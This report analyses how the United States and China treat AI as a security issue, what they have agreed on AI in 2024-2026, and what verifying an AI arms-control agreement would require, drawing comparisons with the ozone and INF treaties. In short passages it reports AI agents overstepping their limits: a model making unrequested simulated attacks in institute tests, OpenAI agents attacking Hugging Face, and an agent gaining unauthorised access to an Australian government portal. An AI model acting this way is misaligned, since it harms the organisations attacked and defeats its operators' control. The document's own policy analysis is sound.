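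The chip controls make a slowdown safer for the United States by keeping China behind, but China Daily cited them when it argued that the call for a slower pace was aimed at China.

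## How does describing AI as a security matter change what can be agreed?

Describing AI as a security matter affects what governments can agree on, but whom they name as the threat matters more. Political scientists use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify emergency measures. In 1987, governments mostly treated ozone as a health and environmental problem. Washington and Beijing both securitize AI, and in the United States this has given security agencies more control over it and made some of the work secret.

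### What securitization means

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They thought that calling something a security issue was an act in itself, "like betting, giving a promise, naming a ship," a line that the website E-International Relations quotes in its introduction to the subject. The act has three steps:

1. A speaker with some authority claims that something threatens the survival of a "referent object," meaning whatever the speaker wants to protect. This is usually a nation but can be anything from one person to humanity.
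2. An audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim.
3. The government takes measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy or bypassing the usual rules.

Exceptional measures follow only if the audience accepts the claim that AI is a security threat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that acceptance shows only that the speaker was persuasive, so the threat may still not be real.

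According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the 1998 book covers five sectors in which speakers can securitize an issue: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Officials could therefore have securitized ozone. Whether officials use the security label depends partly on who gains from it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a paper on using AI to classify texts, summarises a study by Arias of how states discuss climate change at the UN. Most states did not present it as a security issue, but the five permanent members of the Security Council were more likely to. Arias argues that they benefit when an issue moves to a body they dominate. Small island states, among the countries most vulnerable to climate change, may resist because they would lose influence over the agenda.

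Securitization also comes in degrees. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a framework with three ways of describing a problem:

| Description | What the speaker claims | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Something will directly harm what we value | Exceptional measures, including secrecy |
| Risk | Present conditions could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | We can manage the problem | Trade-offs with other goods |

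### How officials described ozone

American policy on ozone in 1987 fits the second row. *Ozone Discourses* (Litfin 1994) attributes much of the treaty to "knowledge brokers," a small group of experts who explained atmospheric science to policymakers. They had little political or economic power but persuaded officials to think in generations instead of years.

The ozone experts had a striking image to show. In late 1985 NASA scientists turned satellite measurements into maps of Antarctica, with bright false colours marking where ozone was thinnest. "Hole" was a metaphor, since some ozone always remains, but the maps made it look literal. The New York Times printed one that November, and American public television broadcast a documentary, "The Hole in the Sky," in February 1987. Negotiators officially left the Antarctic hole out of the talks because nobody had yet proved what caused it, but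 Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international assessment of ozone science, still showed delegates the pictures.

The 1986 scientific assessment mattered as much as the pictures. Until the late 1970s, each country had assessed the science for itself, so other countries could easily dismiss the findings. Scientists from many countries produced the 1986 report together, and that same year the Soviet Union released figures on its CFC production for the first time.

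The public argument in Washington over the ozone treaty was about skin cancer. In June 1987 the cartoonist Herblock mocked Interior Secretary Hodel's reported advice to wear hats and sunglasses. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration*, a short history of the cartoon, notes that Hodel always denied proposing this and that the evidence against him is weak. It also quotes Secretary of State Shultz calling the treaty an instrument for protecting "a critical global environmental resource."

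The language used about ozone depletion was urgent, but it did not refer to a foreign enemy. Manufacturers and consumers everywhere, including Americans, were causing the harm. The EPA could therefore propose ordinary regulation, the State Department could negotiate under the UN's environment programme, and the Pentagon was one of many interested departments.

### How Washington describes AI

American politicians described AI as a contest with China well before the present generation of models. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) traces this language in the Senate to Ted Cruz in 2016. In June 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, described the rivalry as a new Cold War with AI as its central technology, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. A year later Brian Mast,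 chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

The same thinking appears in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications) and Homeland Security to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The Commerce Department's standards institute, the scientific body closest to the subject, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic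 asset and a new means of attack.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined such language more systematically. They collected 25 statements by American government bodies, scientific organisations and news outlets, and tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk," "regulation" and "adversary." Government agencies used both threat and risk language, depending largely on what each agency does. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety used mostly risk language. The scientific organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity. The researchers looked for texts that explicitly discussed security, risks or threats, so the study can't show how common such language is. They first submitted it in November 2024, before Trump returned to office.

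The theory's second step, acceptance by an audience, is only partly complete. Roll Call cites a 2025 RAND survey in which 37 percent of Americans called US leadership in AI "critical." In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 80 percent said they were concerned about AI, and 70 percent expected it to reduce job opportunities. The public seems to worry at least as much about AI itself as about losing to China. But Congress matters more for spending and export controls, and members of both parties there have accepted the idea of a rivalry with China.

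### How Beijing describes AI

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the Communist Party's concern for its own survival make the message persuasive. Zeng thought this could backfire by turning the AI industry inward and damaging China's chances of leading it. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) adds that the American chatbot's success alarmed Beijing because China was losing ground and because the chatbot could spread unwelcome ideas.

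The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an American reading a Chinese proposal on AI *anquan* may not know whether it concerns accidents, foreign attacks or political control. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes that Chinese engineers use a separate word, *anbao*, for protection against deliberate harm.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what each government means by the word. They ran official texts from 2023 to 2025 through a program that looks at 15 terms at a time and records which ones appear together. They then scored each pair of terms with

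NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x,y),

where *p* is the share of these 15-term windows that contain a term or a pair. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together.

| Texts | Closest term to "safety" or *anquan* | NPMI | Windows containing that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.517 | 975 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | 15 |
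| China | Stability | 0.242 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name: a product that must not injure people, a system that must perform reliably, and a service that must not disturb social order. They think this difference explains coordination failures better than rivalry does.

The last column weakens the American result. The program moves along one term at a time, so a single mention falls into 15 windows, and "robustness" probably appears only once in the American texts. The Chinese result rests on about nine mentions and the European one on at least 65. The texts are also mostly about regulating AI products. Two governments can regulate chatbots differently and still compete for the same chips, so the study doesn't show that rivalry is unimportant.

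Shared terms can hide disagreement. Ozone negotiators had less of this problem, because Soviet and American officials meant the same thing by a tonne of CFC-12.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on national security and criminal misuse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the change removed the concerns of civil society groups from the institute's remit. Ministers created the institute without legislation, and it does not have to tell Parliament when a company refuses access to a model before release.

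The administration also dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying claims about AI, describes the same shift in the names of the international summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026, but notes that each change had its own cause.

An institute's name is weak evidence of what it works on. The British institute's new remit gave the public less say in what to test, but evidently did not stop it from testing for loss of control. The institute's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model made simulated attacks nobody had requested, concerned loss of control as much as national security.

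### What the label changes

Security language affects an agreement through several connected changes:

- **Secrecy.** Under the June order, officials share classified assessments with AI developers. There are good reasons to withhold some of them, since a detailed test of a cyber attack can teach an attacker. But a foreign government can't check a classified result, whereas any government could examine the 1986 ozone assessment.
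- **Fewer scientists.** Someone has to decide who may see classified work. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) notes that security agencies can restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes as well as what they publish. Watson was a British scientist working for an American agency and leading an international panel, a combination that would be hard to arrange inside a classified programme.
- **Zero-sum language.** If China is a supervillain, any Chinese gain looks like an American loss. In Grieco's formula, this raises *k*, the weight that a state gives to its rival's larger gain, so the state rejects agreements it would otherwise accept.
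- **Agencies whose task is to win.** An environment ministry succeeds when pollution falls everywhere, including in rival countries. A defence ministry succeeds when its own country has the advantage. Defence officials may support a treaty that limits an enemy, but they have little reason to propose one that mainly protects the public.

These changes can reinforce each other, because officials who see only secret reports about a rival may find it harder to doubt the threat.

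Security language has been less effective at producing exceptional measures inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the June order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models and that companies take part voluntarily. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) helps explain why. It argues that companies have adopted national-security language to resist regulation, turning policy choices that have several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival." On this account, companies use a threat to argue against making rules, whereas in the theory a threat justifies breaking the ordinary ones.

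Cause and effect are uncertain, since officials may call AI a security matter simply because it has military value. *High vs. Low AGI* concedes that if AI systems could give a decisive military advantage, describing AI as a security matter would be more accurate, whatever anyone's motives. Secrecy and agency control would then result partly from the technology. Halons also had military uses, but these did not lead to secrecy and agency control, so military value seems to make securitization easier but not inevitable.

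### A threat to everyone

Security language can also help an agreement by making leaders pay attention. Buzan and Wæver used the term macrosecuritization for cases in which the threat is to the whole world and countries' separate fears are part of it. Many AI researchers and some company heads describe AI as a threat of this kind.

France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called managing AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today," according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, described a threat "that none can contain alone," according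 to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. Britain's foreign secretary promised to put AI at the centre of the country's 2027 G20 presidency. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing good practice.

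The Security Council meeting drew attention to the issue but produced no commitments. Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House the next day, but the briefing is unlikely to have prompted this, since their officials had already been working on a system for reporting AI incidents. The council had also met on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (UN News, 2025) reports that South Korea's president chaired the 2025 session and that other heads of state attended, but it is evidently easier to bring leaders to the council than to get them to accept limits.

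Moving AI to the Security Council also gives the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, more control over the result, much as Arias describes for climate change. The council has 15 members, and each of these two countries can veto its resolutions. The ozone talks instead took place under a UN agency, where smaller countries such as Norway and New Zealand could argue for a stricter treaty than the large producers wanted.

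### Whom officials name as the threat

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts, and the counts of how often two codes appeared together allow a rough comparison between naming a rival and naming a catastrophe.

| | "Adversary" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation" | 1 | 19 |
| "Militarization" | 18 | 0 |

People who worried about an adversary wrote about military power, while those who worried about a catastrophe wrote about rules. The researchers used the code for regulation 457 times and the code for militarization 575 times, so the contrast doesn't come from one being much rarer. The counts cover what people said, not what governments then did, and a writer who already wants regulation may choose to emphasise catastrophe. Still, every text was included because it discussed AI in terms of security, technological risks or emerging threats, and the remedies differed sharply with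 the danger described.

Whether states describe AI as a security matter matters less than whether they want security from a rival alone or from something that also endangers the rival. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles while each regarded the other as its main enemy, because they also feared nuclear war itself. Dropping the security label would not be enough to produce an agreement. The United States and Britain both declined to sign even the non-binding Paris declaration on AI.

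Officials can't create fear of a shared danger just by choosing their words. Trump has told the UN that he rejects any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he thinks the danger is exaggerated, so a speech about the survival of humanity gives him little reason to accept limits. People can also recast a shared danger as a threat from a rival. Pruet and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that treats a state's loss of control over its AI as an unacceptable threat to other states. It predicts that states will deter each other's most dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them, so fear of uncontrolled AI could cause a conflict.

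An incident may do more than a speech to change which danger officials emphasise. Clément Delangue, the co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council how his company had responded when agents from the American company OpenAI attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face relied on a Chinese AI model for part of its defence, because comparable American models had more restrictions.

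## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold a regular dialogue on AI, and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. An American official says their leaders also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these agreements is a treaty or limits how powerful an AI model either country may build. The Vienna Convention of 1985 put no limits on CFCs either, but the governments in Vienna agreed to go on negotiating limits, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Washington and Beijing have not agreed to negotiate limits on AI.

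### Nuclear weapons, 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier in Seoul, about 60 governments, including the United States, had endorsed a non-binding document on military AI that contained much the same statement about nuclear weapons. China had declined to endorse it.

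The Lima statement rules out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself, which neither government was known to want. It does not cover AI that detects missile launches or recommends a response. An officer with ten minutes to judge a computer's warning still makes the decision, but may have little other information.

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Biden and Xi had arranged near San Francisco in November 2023. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), which relays the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, reports that the Chinese side wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. No second round took place before Biden left office. In 2024 each country also co-sponsored a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on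 AI that the other had drafted.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days after he left, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. The spokesman gave no date or agenda. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit. Both promised "strategic stability," but she found that they meant different things by it.

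The talks began in September, as part of trade negotiations in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry counts this as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The American trade representative said export controls were not on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. The agenda therefore left out the American restrictions that China had complained about in Geneva, which were the part of AI policy Beijing had most wanted to change.

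Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House published its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI, which are almost identical. Both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise a communication channel for incidents. The American text says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026," and the Chinese text says "in November 2026." The American text also calls the technology "super intelligence," a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese passage calls it AI instead.

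The American text does not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could still be useful. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. This would work only if the company noticed the break-in and told Washington, Washington told Beijing, and Beijing believed it.

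Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963. In a 1971 agreement, the two governments also listed events that each had to report to the other immediately, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The United States and China have published no such list for AI.

### The exchange due by November

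Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Reports of the speech mention no commitment to slow development or set any caps.

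Shared testing methods could later help the United States and China agree on limits, since they would first need to measure the same thing in the same way. The joint scientific assessment of 1986 allowed countries to do this for ozone. But a government that explains how it tests AI models for dangerous cyber skills may reveal what its own models can do.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, so either government could count that meeting as the exchange. Neither seems to have announced a separate session of officials. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say in his speech whether the incident channel was operating, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*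 reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides still had to settle the channel's details.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

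The Chinese account is different. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." The sentence does not mention armed forces or record an agreement between the two countries. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026), and China's 2023 initiative on AI governance had already made the same point.

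Both accounts could be true, since Xi may have accepted Bessent's version in private and seen no reason to publish it. But the two principles cover different things. A company that trained a model it could no longer control would violate Xi's principle, but would violate Bessent's only if an armed force used the model.

Bessent also described the understanding in three ways in the same interview, and they differ in how much they would forbid:

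- Humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would stop a drone from choosing its own target.
- AI may not be "autonomous for major military actions." Small actions are exempt, and nobody has said what counts as major.
- No major operation begins "without a human being involved." Once a commander had ordered the attack, drones could choose targets themselves.

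Only the last two are easily compatible with the Pentagon's plan to stockpile millions of autonomous weapons. Even the first would not have prevented the American strike on the school in Minab, because people approved that strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

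Bessent said in the same interview that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He did not think the understanding affected competition between the two countries, which may be why the two leaders could agree on it.

### What each agreement requires

| Agreement | Form | Binding? | Can the other side check? | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
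| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | A sentence in each government's account | No | No | None; covers one use |
| Regular dialogue (2026) | Similar passages in two official texts | No | Yes, since both must attend | None |
| Incident channel (2026) | Similar passages in two official texts | No | Partly; a government can stay silent | None |
| Humans in military decisions (2026) | Bessent's television interview | No | No | None; would cover one use |

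The agreements are non-binding, but they still have some value because a government that broke one would embarrass itself and give its rival an excuse to do the same. They are easy to drop, though, and depend heavily on Xi and Trump, who has two years left in office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

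Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. The main business left for that meeting is trade, including tariff cuts and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and the plan might include AI. The wider summit is unlikely to produce an agreement on AI. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, and Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) described in July how American officials had cut down the agenda.

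### Is this the Vienna Convention stage?

The Vienna Convention committed its members only to cooperate on research and exchange information, and the US-China dialogue promises much the same. The convention did not take effect until September 1988, a year after diplomats had finished the Montreal Protocol. The weak legal form of the AI agreements is therefore a poor reason to dismiss them.

A better reason is that the agreements between the United States and China contain no plan to negotiate limits. The Vienna conference passed a separate resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol on CFCs and to call a diplomatic conference to adopt it, in 1987 if possible. That conference opened in Montreal in September 1987. The equivalent for AI would be for Trump and Xi to instruct their officials to negotiate a particular limit by a particular date, and neither government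 has published anything close to that.

The disagreement in 1985 was also narrower. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, so both sides accepted some form of limit. On AI, neither the United States nor China has proposed a limit to the other. Trump opposes international regulation, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Beijing speaks more warmly of cooperation, but its Foreign Ministry dismissed the American companies' calls for a slower pace as "fear-mongering."

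The AI dialogue includes only the United States and China, with no host to draft a compromise when they disagree. In the ozone talks, some signatories of the Vienna Convention were keener on controls than the largest producers, and the head of the UN's environment programme pushed the negotiations forward.

The chip controls add a further difficulty. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. During the ozone talks no government was trying to keep another from obtaining the technology under discussion. China has also broken off talks over unrelated disputes. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and suspended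 arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations, so it could also end if the trade truce collapses.

The dialogue has continued so far. Xi welcomed Trump warmly two days after the chip rule came out, and the Chinese account of their meeting still included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Beijing may think it has a better chance of softening the controls by talking than by walking out.

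Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, giving governments a common reason to act quickly. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a smaller effect. They helped persuade Washington and Beijing to set up a way of warning each other, but have not led either to propose a limit.

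## What does an agreement need once AI is treated as an arms-control problem?

An arms-control agreement on AI needs checks that catch a violation early enough for the other side to respond, without exposing secrets that an enemy could exploit. The ozone treaty needed very little checking. For AI, the most promising approach is to count and monitor advanced chips. Some of the necessary tools work on a small scale, but no rival states are known to have tried them on each other.

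### Two treaties in 1987

In September 1987 American and Soviet negotiators agreed to the Montreal Protocol, under which each government reports its own production of and trade in CFCs. On 8 December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which gave each country the right, for 13 years, to inspect the other's missile sites.

Benedick had described this difference in May, in his paper for the US Department of State. He wrote that treaties outside arms control traditionally "rely on sovereign states to honor their obligations." He thought that searching for hidden CFC plants would be expensive and probably ineffective because of the large areas of land to cover, and that trade rules could at least keep the plants' output off the world market. He wanted strong reporting rules and suggested studying whether inspection teams could investigate alleged violations.

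The Soviet Union's size did not stop Washington from insisting on inspections when the subject was missiles. According to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), Moscow accepted intrusive inspection in principle in October 1986, and American negotiators presented a comprehensive system in March 1987, two months before Benedick wrote his paper. Hidden missiles were a greater danger than hidden CFC plants, because one missile could destroy a city, while one plant would slightly worsen a harm that every country shared.

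The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The numbers below come from International Information Programs, a US State Department office.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |
| Main types | 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing II | 718 SS-12, 654 SS-20 |
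| Plant under permanent watch | Magna, Utah | Votkinsk, Russia |

The two countries had three years to destroy the missiles, and inspectors stayed for ten years after that. They made five kinds of inspection:

- They first checked the numbers that each government had declared.
- They watched the other side destroy its missiles.
- They confirmed that former missile bases had closed.
- They visited declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and 10 times a year for the last five.
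- Up to 30 of them kept a continuous watch outside one plant in each country.

Even the INF Treaty therefore began with self-reporting, but each side could check the other's list.

Votkinsk was difficult to inspect because workers there also assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) describes a sensor that American officials devised to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Inspectors also used a neutron detector, according to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different radiation even though they looked the same from outside.

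Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. Continued inspections might not have caught the missile, since inspectors could visit only the sites on an agreed list. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

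### Why inspection can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because states don't want inspectors to see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. They say that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole reason, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

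The INF talks nearly failed because inspections to verify compliance could also expose military secrets. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections "anytime anywhere," and Moscow refused. American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar in American factories. The CIA even recommended having no inspections. The eventual treaty left room for some Soviet cheating in order to better protect American secrets.

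Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model shows how much checking an agreement needs. One state may arm in secret while the other watches it. Ignoring the small discount for waiting, the first state keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it before it succeeds. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that one can offer the other for good behaviour. *G* is what the cheating state gains from success compared with having no agreement, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward the cheating state expects to lose, whether it is detected or succeeds, since success also reveals the cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

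The next table uses invented numbers, with λ at 10% and *k* at 1.

| Agreement covers | G | S | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical like CFCs | 5 | 20 | None |
| An ordinary weapon | 100 | 20 | 39% |
| A very powerful weapon | 200 | 20 | 94% |
| A decisive weapon | 300 | 20 | Even 100% is too low |
| A decisive weapon that could also ruin its owner | 300 | 50 | 53% |

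In the first row the secret programme isn't worth its cost, so Benedick could rely on reporting. The fourth row is roughly how AI looks to an official who expects a permanent lead. The last row assumes that both governments think a race could end in disaster even for the winner. Avoiding the race is then worth much more, so an agreement becomes possible again even with imperfect inspection. A shared danger therefore partly replaces inspection, provided that both governments believe in it.

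Inspectors raise τ, but they may also learn where to strike. If the visits that raise τ to 94% would also leave the inspected state much weaker in a war, it will refuse them, and no agreement can satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. The security office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded his life, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while supporting attempts to overthrow him. He obstructed inspectors even though by then he had no banned weapons to hide, and American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had them.

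A government may also oppose inspections because they would expose its weakness. In the 1930s France wanted inspectors to check any limits on air and land forces. Britain resisted, partly because inspections would have revealed how few weapons it had. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard," and officials feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A government whose AI was less advanced than its rivals assumed might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

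One remedy is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. This works only if the state trusts the inspector to keep everything else secret, and Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors.

### Missiles, CFCs and AI on two scales

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off worst, comparing weapons on two scales. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on whether the two versions differ physically, are produced separately, and are deployed differently, and on how long it takes to convert a civilian version into a weapon. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who can't tell the uses apart need to see more, and when the technology is widely used, they also learn more about other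 things.

Military and space rockets became easier to tell apart during the Cold War. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted inspections of both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in underground silos and space rockets were larger and looked different, and the two countries agreed to limits that they checked by satellite alone. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to the changes in the rockets. If satellites made the difference, better monitoring tools might be enough for AI, but if the rockets did, governments may first have to make military AI look different from civilian AI.

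Space technology was the opposite case. In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning weapons that attack satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The Americans said they would never use the Shuttle that way, but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much.

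Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases and judged that 23 strongly support their theory. They call the worst combination, indistinguishable and widely used, the "dead zone." Only one of the five cases in it produced an agreement, the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections. Their cases cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so the CFC row below extends their scheme beyond what they studied. The AI row is their forecast.

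| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Agreements with various checks |
| INF missiles | Yes | Widely by armed forces, hardly by civilians | Inspection, limited in place and time |
| CFCs | No | Widely by both | Limits on total output, with self-reporting |
| AI | No | Widely by both | No agreement expected |

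On these two scales, CFCs resemble AI more than missiles do. A drum of CFC-113 looked the same whether it was going to a television factory or a missile plant. The ozone treaty limited total output, so nobody had to tell the uses apart. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, since inspectors could not easily check what a missile would carry in a war. The dead zone is therefore a problem mainly for agreements that ban military uses while permitting civilian ones.

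A cap on the total computing power used to train an AI model would be simple and would also avoid that problem, but it would require governments to give up useful civilian AI. Giving up CFCs or ground-launched cruise missiles involved less sacrifice, because industry found substitutes for most CFCs and the missiles had almost no civilian use.

### Would states want limits, and could they keep them?

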